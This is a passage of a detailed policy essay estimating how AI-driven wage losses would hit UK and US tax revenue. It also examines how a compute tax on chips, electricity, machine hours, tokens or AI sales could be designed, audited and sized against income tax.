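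The 46 per cent rate is probably too high for this purpose. The OBR seems to have divided all income tax and National Insurance, nearly 19 per cent of GDP, by wages and salaries. That total includes income tax on pensions, rent and dividends, which wouldn't halve if wages did. If a fifth of income tax comes from these sources, the rate on wages is closer to 41 per cent and the overall loss is less than 3 per cent of GDP. Counting the tax on dividends as a tax on profits would reduce the loss further.

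The scenario also assumes that British corporation tax and capital gains tax can reach the extra profits at the usual rates, which makes the loss look too small. Much of the money could go to AI companies abroad, which the OBR lists as a risk, and the OBR also says existing taxes may not be able to collect the income efficiently. The growth assumption makes the loss look too large, because it would be strange for the economy to produce no more than it would have without AI if AI took over half of all paid work.

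If every pound of wages became profit, as in Blomfield's more extreme case, and GDP did not change, Britain would lose roughly 7.6 per cent of GDP in tax at the same two rates, or about a fifth of all tax revenue. An economy 25 per cent larger would make up the loss. So even the end of wages wouldn't bankrupt the state if existing taxes could still reach the profits, which is a very big assumption.

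Income tax revenue would fall more steeply than total tax revenue. If it halved along with wages, as the OBR's method implies, it would raise about 6 per cent of GDP in 2075-76, or 16 per cent of government receipts. That is below the one-fifth mark in the test for a partly true prediction, so a halving of wages by 2032 would satisfy that part of the test. The test also requires a substantial compute tax.

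The government could raise more from whatever wages remain by letting tax-free allowances and tax thresholds lag behind pay. The OBR calculates that if thresholds rose only with prices until 2075-76, income tax would grow from 12 to 18 per cent of GDP. That would more than cover the loss in its AI scenario, but the calculation assumes that average pay grows 1.7 percentage points a year faster than prices. If AI held wages down, this extra revenue would shrink when the government most needed it.

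### American projections in which revenue rises

In a study published in July 2026, economists John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Budget Lab at Yale, a research centre on public finances, projected that AI would increase US tax revenue. In their rapid-growth case, AI adds up to $216 billion to federal revenue in 2030, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*. That would put revenue up to 3.3 per cent above the forecast by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's budget forecaster.

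Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports that the economy grows by 3.3 per cent a year in this case while the labour share falls. In a second case, AI adds only slowly to growth, and revenue hardly changes. Both cases keep current tax law, which favours capital. The top rate of federal income tax on wages is 37 per cent, against 21 per cent for company profits and 23.8 per cent for gains on investments held for more than a year. Retirement accounts and charities, which own a lot of capital, pay even less.

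If labour and capital kept their 2026 shares, the increase in revenue would be about twice as large. The shift from wages to capital therefore costs the government around $216 billion a year, or roughly 3 per cent of its revenue. Growth brings in about twice that, so there is still a net gain in revenue in 2030, well within Blomfield's six years. But Yale's rapid case is mild compared with his, because an economy growing at 3.3 per cent a year has not replaced most of its workers. The study shows that AI could be very successful without making income tax unworkable, but it doesn't show what would happen if almost nobody had a job.

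In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) considered a harsher case over 30 years, in which AI raises unemployment by 2 percentage points and reduces the share of adults in the labour force by 4 points. All the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population, and people who keep their jobs earn no more than they would have without AI. GDP ends up about 35 per cent higher than it would have been without AI.

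Federal debt after 30 years is still 49 per cent of GDP lower than in the CBO's projection, at about 126 per cent instead of 175. Dynan and colleagues assume that the government collects only 15 per cent of the new capital income. To get this figure, they suppose that half of the income comes from new investments that earn a normal return, just enough to make them worthwhile, and is taxed at about 10 per cent. The other half comes from existing assets and unusually high profits, and is taxed at about 28 per cent. They then subtract something for evasion. If the richest fifth received the extra income as a mixture of wages and profits, the rate would be 25.9 per cent and debt would be 94 per cent of GDP lower.

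Very little of this improvement comes from tax revenue rising relative to GDP. Dynan and colleagues also model a gentler case, in which AI adds half as much to productivity growth and everyone gains in proportion. Debt then falls by 39 per cent of GDP, with 30 points coming from public spending growing more slowly than GDP and only 2 from higher revenue. American pensions, for example, rise only with prices once people have retired. Congress would have to let pensioners and public services fall further behind the rest of the country for 30 years. Dynan and colleagues doubt that it would, because it has kept most kinds of spending roughly stable relative to GDP in the past.

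The harsh case also leaves out any new help for people who lose their jobs. It removes only about 6 per cent of workers over three decades, whereas in Blomfield's version most people would stop working within six years.

### The cost of supporting people without work

Job losses increase public spending and reduce tax revenue. The OBR estimates that if British unemployment peaked at around 7 per cent, the government would borrow an average of £20 billion a year more than in the OBR's main forecast. A bad recession could cause that much unemployment even if AI played no part.

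The basic payment of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people with low incomes, is about £425 a month for a single person over 25. About 15 million employees would have to lose their jobs for total wages to halve. Paying all of them this amount would cost about £77 billion a year, on top of the £97 billion now spent on Universal Credit and the benefits it is replacing. Some wouldn't qualify, because they had savings or a partner with a good income, but many others would also need help with rent or children.

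Few voters would accept £425 a month as a permanent replacement for a salary. Paying the same 15 million people £15,000 a year, about three-fifths of full-time minimum-wage pay, would cost £225 billion, nearly two-thirds of what income tax raises today.

American estimates suggest that strong growth could cover a bill of this kind if job losses were limited. An earlier Yale study modelled a rise in productivity growth to 2.5 per cent a year. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports that, in the model, the national debt levelled off relative to the economy if there was no mass unemployment. With major job losses and government support for those affected, the public finances still improved, but by less. Faster growth also tends to push up interest rates, as Fortune (2026) notes in its report on the same study, so a government with large debts would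 have to spend some of the gain on interest.

If wages halved by 2032 and the economy did not grow, the British government would lose about £120 billion a year in tax, at the OBR's tax rates and in an economy of today's size. Basic Universal Credit could cost another £77 billion a year. Together with the £133 billion the government already expects to borrow this year, that would leave an annual shortfall of £330 billion, or about 10 per cent of GDP. The government would urgently need new revenue, perhaps from a compute tax, but it could hardly afford to give up the roughly £170 billion a year that income tax would still raise.

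## What a compute tax would be charged on, and how it would be measured

A compute tax could help fill that gap only if HMRC had something it could measure and someone it could charge. Blomfield did not specify what would be taxed or who would pay. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists ten possible taxes on data centres alone, plus others on chips, data, AI companies and employers.

The tax could be charged at six main points between the chip and the customer. The table includes cloud companies, firms such as Amazon that rent out the computers in their data centres.

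| What the tax falls on | Who pays | What someone has to measure | Who can check it | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The importer or buyer | Number or price of chips | Customs officers | Chips already installed |
| Buildings or power capacity | The data centre's owner | Rental value, or size of the grid connection | Official valuers, or the network company | Small server rooms |
| Electricity | The data centre's operator | Kilowatt-hours | The electricity supplier | Power generated on site, unless it has a meter |
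| Machine hours | The cloud company or its customer | Hours rented, or the rent | HMRC, from billing records | Companies that own their machines |
| Tokens | The AI company | Tokens processed | The cloud company or an inspector | Models that a firm runs for itself |
| Price of the AI service | The seller | Sales | HMRC, as it does for VAT | Free, bundled and in-house AI |

The first four taxes also miss computers in other countries. Governments can measure chips and electricity fairly easily, but both are poor guides to how much paid work AI has taken over. Tokens and prices track that work more closely but are harder to measure. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) compared taxes on tokens, on bought computing time, and on electricity and water. They found gaps or drawbacks in all of them and did not recommend one.

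### Chips, buildings and electricity

Britain imports almost all of its AI chips, and a handful of companies design them, so customs officers could collect a chip tax at the border. The buyer would pay once. A 10 per cent tax on a £30,000 chip would be £3,000, or £600 a year if the chip ran for five years, however much it was used. Chips already in use would not be taxed, so buyers would rush to order more as soon as the government suggested the tax.

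The law would also have to define an AI chip. The processors in gaming computers can run AI too, and manufacturers can design around any definition. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of powerful chips with very fast connections. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with slower connections.

A government could instead sell permits to build computing capacity. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) discusses a plan in which countries cap total capacity and companies bid for shares of it. Because companies pay before they build, evasion is harder than with a tax on machines they already own. But countries would have to agree on the cap and closely monitor the zones where companies may build.

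Britain already taxes data-centre buildings through business rates, which depend on the rent a property could fetch. That rent changes little when the owner replaces old servers with the newest AI chips. A data centre's power capacity tracks its computing more closely, and the network company knows the size of every large connection. Ohio has a charge of this kind, although the money goes to the power company, not the state. According to Faivre and Cen, large data centres there must pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they have reserved, for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

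Electricity is easier still to measure because suppliers already meter it. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes a bill that would charge American data centres with more than 1 megawatt of power capacity 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. The bill's sponsor, Representative Andrea Salinas, expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours of taxed electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that all American data centres used the same amount in 2023, so the forecast seems to leave out the growth since then.

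Britain already taxes business electricity through the Climate Change Levy, at about 0.8p per kilowatt-hour. Suppliers add the levy to the bill, so HMRC could collect a higher rate from data centres without building a new system. HMRC would also need meters on private generators, since some operators make their own power. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, ran its Memphis data centre partly on gas turbines.

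A tax on electricity would need a high rate to raise much from AI, because electricity is a small part of what AI computing costs. Suppose a chip, with its share of the server and the cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts and rents for £2 an hour. A tax of 1p per kilowatt-hour would add 1.5p an hour, which is less than 1 per cent of the rent. To raise as much as a 10 per cent tax on the rent, the government would have to charge about 13p per kilowatt-hour.

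Many data centres run bank payments, video streaming and ordinary websites as well as AI, and a meter at the gate records only the total electricity used. If a data centre uses 100 million kilowatt-hours a year and 40 per cent of that goes on AI, a tax of 13p per kilowatt-hour on all of it raises £13 million. Customers with nothing to do with AI, such as banks and broadcasters, bear £7.8 million of that. If the tax covers only the AI share, an operator who reports 30 per cent instead of 40 saves £1.3 million.

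Separate meters for the halls that hold AI chips would help, but some uses of those chips are hard to classify. Faivre and Cen ask whether a search engine counts as AI if the data from its searches later trains an AI model. They suggest that a firm that advertises a product as AI should pay tax on all its data-centre use. This would discourage companies from calling everything AI, but they could also drop the label without changing what they do.

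### Machine hours

Cloud companies already charge for computing by the hour, so they have the records a tax on machine time would need. This tax has an advantage over a token tax because it would cover training as well as inference. A company could spend billions of pounds training a model before it sold any tokens.

A fixed charge per hour would be the same for slow and fast machines. Nvidia's B200 chip, announced in 2024, can do about seven times as many calculations a second as its A100 from 2020, so a charge of 10p an hour would cost the A100's user about seven times as much per calculation as the B200's user. Faivre and Cen consider a percentage of the rent more natural because better machines cost more to rent.

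The largest technology companies own many of the data centres they use, so they pay no rent for them. Faivre and Cen see this as the main weakness of the tax, since it gives big firms a reason to build their own data centres. A government could also tax in-house use, but only with a fixed charge per hour, because there is no price to take a percentage of. Companies could then rent or own depending on which was taxed less. Democratic senator Ron Wyden's proposed tax on the receipts of American data-centre operators, which Leddy also describes, might have the same gap, because a company receives no payment for using its own data centre.

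### Why tokens are hard to compare

The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin doubts that anyone could define the thing to be taxed. "How do you actually identify one token in a digital world", he asked in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Tokens can be counted exactly for any one model, because each model comes with a tokeniser, a program that cuts text into tokens. Counting is harder across models because a token from one is not the same as a token from another.

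A company designs its own tokeniser, so if the tax were a fixed charge per token, it could cut its tax by making each token longer. If the average token grew from four letters to eight, the same page would contain half as many tokens. Token counts also vary by language. In 2023 Petrov and colleagues found that some tokenisers needed up to 15 times as many tokens for the same text in one language as in another. A British shopkeeper who used AI in Burmese could therefore pay several times as much tax as one who used it in English.

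The number of tokens also depends on the task. According to Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer*, simple text takes fewer tokens than computer code, images or video. Before giving a short answer, many models now write long passages of reasoning that the customer never sees, so a one-line reply can involve thousands of tokens.

Token prices also vary widely. In late 2025 OpenAI charged 40 cents per million output tokens for GPT-5 nano, its smallest model of that generation, and $120 for GPT-5 pro. Digital Today reported in May that the American investor Mark Cuban had proposed a tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens. At those prices, a tax close to that limit would more than double the price of GPT-5 nano's output but add less than half a per cent to the price of GPT-5 pro's, even though GPT-5 pro is more likely to replace an accountant.

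### The audit that Irwin, Wu and Barez propose

*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper for one of the main machine-learning conferences, sets out a detailed design for a token tax. The tax would be a percentage of the price an AI company charges for tokens. The cloud company that runs the model would calculate the tax and report it to the government. AI companies below a certain revenue would pay nothing, and rates would differ between families of models. Irwin, Wu and Barez aren't very worried about differences between tokenisers, because the tax would encourage companies to make theirs more efficient, but they take differences between languages more seriously.

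They assume that some companies will cheat. Only the AI company can see exactly how its model produced an answer, so it could bill customers for one number of tokens and report a lower number to the authorities. It could also run a different model from the one it names. The cloud company would therefore check the figures in up to three ways, moving to the next only if the last one failed:

1. It compares the reported tokens with its own records and tests the model from the outside, using only questions and answers.
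2. It ignores the reported number and charges a standard amount, based on average use for that type of model and language.
3. Outside auditors inspect how the model generates its answers.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do the first two reliably. For now, every audit would need the outside inspectors, whom they want to use only as a last resort because AI companies treat this information as a trade secret. They still rate token taxes "high" for how easily governments could audit them, the same as corporation tax, but that rating is for a system they hope researchers will build and that HMRC could not use today.

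Researchers have made some progress on the outside tests. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a statistical test that an auditor can run answer by answer. The test works like a series of bets that are fair if the company is honest. The auditor shouldn't win much against an honest company, so a long winning run is evidence of false reporting. But *Token Inflation* (2026) concludes that current audits can discourage false counts but can't guarantee correct ones. A guarantee would need proof of the computing itself, for example from secure hardware, cryptography or a trusted third party that repeats the work. Irwin and colleagues recommend research on secure hardware and on hidden patterns in a model's text that would identify the model and help to verify the count.

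The idea of a standard charge comes from Norway's oil taxes. Norway sets an official price for oil because a company could otherwise sell to its own subsidiary at an artificially low price and pay less tax. But Norway replaces only the price, and still uses meters to measure the quantity of oil. With tokens, the standard would replace the quantity, which is the figure in doubt. If the standard were 2,000 tokens an answer, a company whose answers used 20,000 would gain by having its reports rejected, because it would then pay a tenth of what it owed.

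The cloud company might not be an independent checker either. Google develops AI models and runs them in its own data centres. Irwin and colleagues say the same duties would apply to a company that does both, but it would then be auditing itself.

Much of this measurement seems unnecessary for the proposed tax. If the tax is 10 per cent of the bill, HMRC needs to know the size of the bill, not the number of tokens. It already checks sales figures for VAT. Token counts would matter if the tax were a fixed amount per token, or if the AI being taxed had no price.

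### Who counts as the final customer

A larger problem for Blomfield's prediction is that Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, while most of the AI that replaces employees is bought by businesses. A person who pays for a chatbot at home would pay the tax, but a business that buys AI to produce something else would not. Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy*, published by Brookings, also separates final AI services from productive investment. Economists have strong reasons for leaving business purchases untaxed.

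The firm that replaced its £60,000 accountant with £8,250 of software would pay no token tax under this design, which exempts businesses. If businesses were covered, a 10 per cent tax on the software would raise £825, whereas the state used to collect £22,900 on the accountant's wages. Irwin and colleagues present the token tax as a kind of robot tax, meant to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers, but it would do very little to achieve that with businesses exempt.

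The remaining tax is close to an extra rate of VAT on AI. British consumers already pay 20 per cent VAT on a chatbot subscription, and most businesses can reclaim it. Charging consumers an extra 10 per cent would be simple to run, but it would tax people's private use of AI rather than the work AI does for employers.

### Objections to a token tax

Irwin and colleagues consider the objection that a token tax would discourage innovation and drive AI companies abroad. They answer that a government could exempt small firms and phase the tax in only once AI profits reach "transformative levels". They also argue that a tax on final consumption, unlike a tax on capital, does not weaken the incentive to invest.

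The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal. Similarly, the argument goes, if AI becomes cheaper, people will use it for far more things, and a tax could stop some of those uses from ever developing. Irwin and colleagues give a similar answer to this argument. They would wait to impose the tax until AI was already producing dramatic growth, and they consider unemployment and inequality the greater danger.

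Profits are a poor signal for when to start a compute tax. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable, and that AI companies may be replacing workers long before they make money. The unemployment rate is a more direct signal, and according to Leddy, it would determine the tax rate in the bill that Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in August.

Irwin and colleagues also expect resistance from the United States and China, where most of the AI industry is based. The United States threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital companies, and Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act together because a group is harder to threaten than a single state. They answer the objection that the system would be a bureaucratic nightmare by arguing that its costs would be small compared with the revenue governments stand to lose. That is plausible if AI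 wipes out most wages, but they don't estimate either amount.

### What happens as AI gets cheaper

The tax can be a fixed amount per token or a percentage of the price. If the price of a million tokens falls from £10 to £1, a fixed tax of £1 per million tokens rises from 10 per cent of the price to 100 per cent. With a 10 per cent sales tax, the revenue from a million tokens falls from £1 to 10p.

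Epoch AI's September estimate, that the price of AI is falling thirteenfold a year, gives an idea of how soon this would matter. The table applies it to a million tokens that cost £10 today:

| | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price before tax | £10.00 | 77p | 6p |
| Fixed tax of £1, as a share of the price | 10% | 130% | 1,690% |
| Customer's total with the fixed tax | £11.00 | £1.77 | £1.06 |
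| Amount raised by a 10% tax | £1.00 | 7.7p | 0.6p |
| Customer's total with the 10% tax | £11.00 | 85p | 6.5p |

The fixed tax would keep the customer's price above £1 however cheap the technology became. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, argues that such a tax would either become confiscatory as prices fell or raise very little if the government cut the rate to match. It claims that token prices have been falling about 200-fold a year, far faster than Epoch's estimate. At Epoch's pace, a fixed tax equal to 10 per cent of the price at one spring Budget would exceed 100 per cent of the price by the next.

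Prices fall more slowly for customers who always buy the latest model. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023 and $10 for GPT-5 in August 2025, so the price roughly halved each year. GPT-5 was also a much better model, so the price of a given level of ability fell much faster. Even if prices only halved each year, a fixed tax that began at 10 per cent of the price would reach 320 per cent after five years.

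Revenue from a percentage tax depends on how much customers spend in total. If the price per token falls thirteenfold while total spending on AI doubles, customers are using 26 times as many tokens, and the tax raises twice as much. A fixed tax per token would raise 26 times as much if it didn't change people's behaviour, but it would change their behaviour when it was larger than the price.

A tax on calculations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), is another kind of fixed charge. Irwin and colleagues accept that a FLOP tax might be easier to audit than a token tax, but they object that it would fall if a model needed fewer calculations to replace the same amount of human work. In their example, a model writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens, and its developer then finds a way to do this with half the calculations. The FLOP tax would halve, but they say the token tax would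 stay the same.

That is true only of a fixed tax per token. Under the percentage tax they propose, the tax would also fall if the developer lowered its price to pass on the saving. They do suggest that governments could combine token and FLOP taxes.

Taxes on electricity and machine-hours have the same weakness as a FLOP tax. If better software lets a chip produce twice as many tokens in an hour, the tax on each token halves. Customers benefit, and revenue does not fall if companies keep buying more chips and using more power.

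Growiec and colleagues argue that hardware would be better to tax in the long run. In their model, the economy needs both physical machines and the intelligence to direct them. Once AI can do every essential task, companies can copy the software onto all the machines they have, so machines become scarce. Owners of chips and robots then receive nearly all income, while AI software's share shrinks towards zero, along with the revenue from taxing it. They expect a token tax to reduce inequality at first, perhaps by more than a tax on capital, but to stop working later.

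In the model, AI software and hardware are separate things to tax. An actual token price also has to cover chips and electricity, so a percentage tax on that price would take a share of what the chips earn too. The argument is still a good reason to doubt a tax aimed only at AI companies' software profits, because competition could reduce those profits while chip owners made large ones.

### AI without a price of its own

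A tax on sales would miss the work an AI company has its own model do, such as writing code or testing the next model. According to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced* (2026), the companies liable under Casar's bill include those that develop a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) as well as those that sell access to one. The government would still have to value the work done internally. It could count the tokens, or estimate what an outside customer would have paid. Tax authorities already make that kind of estimate when one part of a multinational company sells to another.

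Other firms can avoid buying AI by running it themselves. Developers of open models publish the numbers that make up their models, so a bank can download a model and run it on its own machines. The developer may not know that the bank is using it. Irwin and colleagues regard this as a core problem for their design. They suggest research into an international register of advanced chips, and into hardware that could confirm how a firm was using them. Cuban's plan exempts open models and AI that people run on their own devices, to protect innovation.

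Faivre and Cen think few ordinary companies would build their own AI to avoid the tax, because it is expensive, but they recognise that this depends on the rate. A firm that spends £1 million a year on AI would save £100,000 by escaping a 10 per cent tax, which might not pay for the engineers it would need. At 100 per cent it would save £1 million. A low tax could survive this kind of avoidance, but a tax meant to replace income tax might have to be high.

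AI sold as part of another product has no separate price. If an office software package costs £12 a month with AI and £9 without, the AI is worth about £3. But once the seller withdraws the cheaper version, HMRC can no longer make that comparison. A seller could also charge very little for the AI and more for installation or advice. Growiec and colleagues say companies can probably manipulate the price of AI more easily than the rent on physical capital.

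Free services are even harder to tax by percentage. A chatbot funded by advertising charges its users nothing, so a 10 per cent tax on the price would raise nothing. A fixed tax per token would apply to every free answer, and the company would have to pay it out of advertising revenue, limit free use or start charging.

Casar's bill would tax a company's tokens or its revenue, whichever is higher, so that companies can't escape the tax by redefining a token, according to TaxProf Blog. This would work well against a company that made its tokens longer, since its revenue would stay the same, and against a free service, which has plenty of tokens. It would work much less well against a bank that runs an open model on its own machines.

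Faivre and Cen suggest combining a token tax on AI services with an electricity tax on data centres, because the electricity tax would also apply to training and in-house use. A company that bought AI from a British data centre would then pay twice, once through the token tax and again when the data centre passed on its electricity tax. Parliament could prevent this by letting sellers subtract the electricity tax from the token tax they owed, but sellers would need to know how much electricity each service used. Companies could also lobby over every such rule. Faivre and Cen warn that AI firms have the money and technical knowledge to win narrow definitions and exemptions, while the workers and taxpayers who would benefit from the revenue are harder to organise. They conclude that a government would have to target the tax carefully and keep adjusting it.

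Britain could introduce a percentage tax on AI companies' sales sooner than any other version. In October 2018 the government announced the Digital Services Tax, a 2 per cent tax on the British revenue of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces, and it began charging the tax in April 2020. A similar tax on AI could be running well before 2032. HMRC could also charge large data centres a higher rate of electricity tax through the bills that suppliers already send. A tax that depended on an exact count of tokens, or on knowing what every privately owned chip was doing, would need tools that researchers are still trying to invent.

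## How much a compute tax could raise in Britain

To replace income tax today, a compute tax would have to raise nearly five times what Britain spends on AI, even on a generous estimate of that spending. The OBR expects income tax to raise £365 billion in 2026-27 and £464 billion in 2031-32. With National Insurance, the totals are £580 billion and £721 billion. (For comparison with other receipts, the OBR's figure for this year is better than HMRC's £347 billion.)

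### The tax per kilowatt-hour

The electricity that data centres use in a year equals their capacity in kilowatts, times the 8,760 hours in a year, times their average load, which is the share of that capacity they actually draw. BeBeez's *UK grid operator* quotes an estimate by the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Great Britain's electricity system. It gives a capacity of 2.4 gigawatts, or 2.4 million kilowatts, and yearly use of 7.6 billion kilowatt-hours. The average load is therefore about 36 per cent:

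2.4 million × 8,760 × 0.36 = 7.6 billion kilowatt-hours

Raising £365 billion from 7.6 billion kilowatt-hours would require a tax of £48 per kilowatt-hour. British businesses typically pay about 25p for a kilowatt-hour of electricity, so the tax would be nearly 200 times the price. The tax on a chip that draws 1.5 kilowatts and rents for £2 an hour would be £72 for every hour it ran.

The 7.6 billion may be too high, because it rests on an assumption about how much of their capacity data centres use. Shah (2026), in *Data centre electricity consumption in Great Britain, 2020*, matched electricity meters to 242 data centres and found that they used 4.5 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024. That count leaves out data centres that companies run only for themselves. At the other extreme, IET's *UK and US data centres now consume around 6% of national electricity* reports a share that would come to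 about 15 billion. The table uses this year's tax receipts throughout:

| Estimate of electricity use | Billion kWh a year | Tax per kWh to replace income tax | With National Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter readings, 2024 | 4.5 | £81 | £129 |
| Capacity and average load | 7.6 | £48 | £76 |
| 6% of British electricity | 15 | £24 | £39 |
| NESO's forecast for 2030 | 20 | £18 | £29 |

All of these estimates include computing unrelated to AI. NESO says existing data centres mainly serve traditional users such as banks, so a tax on AI alone would have to be several times higher to raise the same amount.

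A more realistic rate would be about 27p per kilowatt-hour, or 20 per cent of the chip's rent. This would raise £2 billion a year on 7.6 billion kilowatt-hours. The Climate Change Levy already raises £1.8 billion from business energy.

### The tax rate on sales

Nobody publishes an official figure for British spending on AI. The ONS says it can't even identify the output of data centres separately, partly because it classifies each business by its main activity. A property company that owns a data centre, for example, counts as real estate.

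The best British figure covers cloud computing. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, according to Data Centre Review's *AWS, Microsoft to face competition probe* (2025). Spending had grown by nearly 30 per cent a year since 2020. At that pace, it would reach £17.7 billion in 2026.

Wider estimates have to start from worldwide spending and assume a British share. Four per cent seems reasonable, since Britain produces about 3.5 per cent of the world's output and is richer than average. Amazon's cloud business made a similar share of its worldwide sales in Britain in 2024, about 4 to 5 per cent. Those British sales were £3.2 to £4.2 billion, or between 30 and 40 per cent of the British market.

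Minonne (2026), in *Global Public Cloud Spending to Surpass $1 Trillion in 2026*, forecasts worldwide spending on a broader definition of cloud services that includes finished software. The research firm Gartner (2026) expects the world to spend $2.59 trillion on AI this year. A separate forecast by Gartner (2026) puts spending on rented AI computing, the market closest to a tax on machine hours, at only $42 billion. At $1.35 to the pound, the rate implied by the OBR's forecasts, Britain's share looks like this:

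| What the tax falls on | British spending, 2026 | Raised by a 20% tax | Rate to replace income tax | With National Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented AI computing | £1.2bn | £0.2bn | 29,400% | 46,600% |
| Cloud infrastructure | £17.7bn | £3.5bn | 2,060% | 3,270% |
| All public cloud services | £30bn | £5.9bn | 1,230% | 1,960% |
| All AI spending | £77bn | £15bn | 480% | 760% |

These rates assume that the tax doesn't make anyone buy less, which is absurd at 480 per cent, let alone 29,400.

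The £77 billion is also more than a government could tax. AI infrastructure makes up $1.43 trillion of the worldwide total, according to IT Brief UK, and technology companies are doing most of that spending. Cloud companies buy servers and then charge customers to use them, so the total counts some computing twice. Much of the infrastructure is also being built in the United States. Without infrastructure, Britain's 4 per cent share comes to £34 billion, and a 20 per cent tax on that would raise £7 billion.

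Taxing the construction of data centres would not add much. The ONS cites an industry estimate that investment related to data processing could exceed £25 billion over five years. A 20 per cent tax on £5 billion a year would raise £1 billion.

### The profits of the largest companies

British income tax raises almost exactly as much as the combined worldwide profit of Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent, Alphabet. They made about $490 billion (roughly £365 billion) after tax in financial years that ended between June 2025 and January 2026. That includes all the profit from Amazon's shops and Google's adverts.

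If 4 per cent of this business were British, that share would be worth about £54 billion in sales and £15 billion in profit. Even if the government taxed away all of that profit, it would replace only 4 per cent of income tax.

The Digital Services Tax gives a rough idea of what a tax on these companies' sales can raise, though it covers a different mix of companies and services. The OBR expects it to raise £1.1 billion this year at a rate of 2 per cent, which implies taxable sales of about £55 billion. At 20 per cent it would raise £11 billion if sales didn't change.

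### How fast the tax base would have to grow

Britain's compute spending in 2031-32, the last full financial year before Blomfield's six years run out, matters more than its spending today. To raise £464 billion that year, a 20 per cent tax would need a base of £2.3 trillion, or 61 per cent of the OBR's forecast for GDP. To replace National Insurance as well as income tax, it would need a base of £3.6 trillion, or 95 per cent of GDP.

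The table shows how fast each base would have to grow each year for the next five years. The electricity figure uses the charge of 27p per kilowatt-hour.

| Tax base | Yearly growth to replace income tax | With National Insurance | Recent or forecast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented AI computing | 351% | 393% | 96% in 2026, 57% in 2027 (world) |
| Cloud infrastructure | 165% | 189% | Nearly 30% a year, 2020–24 (Britain) |
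| All public cloud services | 139% | 161% | 21% in 2026 (world) |
| All AI spending | 98% | 116% | 47% in 2026, 35% in 2027 (world) |
| Data-centre electricity | 196% | 224% | 9% a year, 2020–24 (Britain) |

Some AI companies have grown this fast. OpenAI's sales rose from about $3.7 billion in 2024 to about $13 billion in 2025, an increase of roughly 250 per cent, and Anthropic's annualised sales rose about ninefold during 2025. But both started small and could grow by taking a tiny share of what companies spend on software and staff. The tax base could reach £2.3 trillion only if AI absorbed most of the economy.

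A smaller compute tax is much easier to imagine. For the prediction to count as true, the tax has to raise only half of what income tax raises now, and for it to count as partly true, 5 per cent of government receipts. Starting from the generous £77 billion, a 20 per cent tax would need the following:

| Target for 2031-32 | Revenue | Base needed | Share of GDP | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
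| 5% of government receipts | £81bn | £407bn | 11% | 40% |
| Half of today's income tax, after inflation | £202bn | £1,009bn | 27% | 67% |
| All income tax | £464bn | £2,319bn | 61% | 98% |
| Income tax and National Insurance | £721bn | £3,607bn | 95% | 116% |

The first target is achievable if AI spending keeps growing at roughly its present pace. But if the tax excludes infrastructure, its base starts at £34 billion and has to grow by 64 per cent a year to meet the target.

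### What Britain plans to build

Official plans for data centres imply growth far below these rates. According to RCR Wireless' *UK sets 6 GW target for AI-capable DC capacity by 2030*, the government wants at least 6 gigawatts of AI-capable capacity by 2030, about three times the current level. Running 6 gigawatts at full power all year would use 53 billion kilowatt-hours. A tax of 27p per kilowatt-hour would raise £14 billion from that, about 4 per cent of what income tax raises now.

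Britain will probably miss the target. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* forecasts only 4.9 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds by 2030. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* cites planning delays, a lack of grid connections and expensive electricity as obstacles. In evidence to Parliament, NESO forecast 5.2 gigawatts by 2030, within a range of 3.7 to 6.3, and electricity use of just over 20 billion kilowatt-hours. Oxford Economics' *Powering the UK Data Boom* (2025), which the nuclear industry commissioned, forecasts 26 billion. At 27p per kilowatt-hour, these forecasts imply revenue of £5 billion to £7 billion.

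The queue for grid connections is far longer. NESO counted requests for 72.8 gigawatts through to 2039, including 40 projects of between 500 and 1,500 megawatts each. The average British data centre in 2025 was 12 megawatts. If companies built every project in the queue and ran them all at full power all year, they would use about two and a half times as much electricity as Great Britain now takes from the grid. The 27p tax would then raise £170 billion, less than half of what income tax raises today.

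NESO doesn't expect all of this to happen, because some of the projects are probably not viable. Data centres also take an average of seven years after connection to reach full demand. One connected today would reach it in about 2033, after Blomfield's deadline.

### What would lower the revenue

A tax makes AI more expensive, so customers would use less of it. Suppose they now spend B on AI, the tax rate is t, and sellers pass the whole tax on. If η measures how strongly customers respond to the price, the revenue is:

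B × t / (1 + t)^η

When η is 0.5, a 10 per cent rise in price reduces use by about 5 per cent. When η is 1, customers cut their use just enough to keep their total spending, including tax, the same, so revenue cannot exceed B at any tax rate. A tax of 2,060 per cent on £17.7 billion of cloud spending would then raise about £17 billion, rather than the £365 billion it would raise if use did not fall. When η is 2, revenue peaks at a quarter of B, at a tax rate of 100 per cent.

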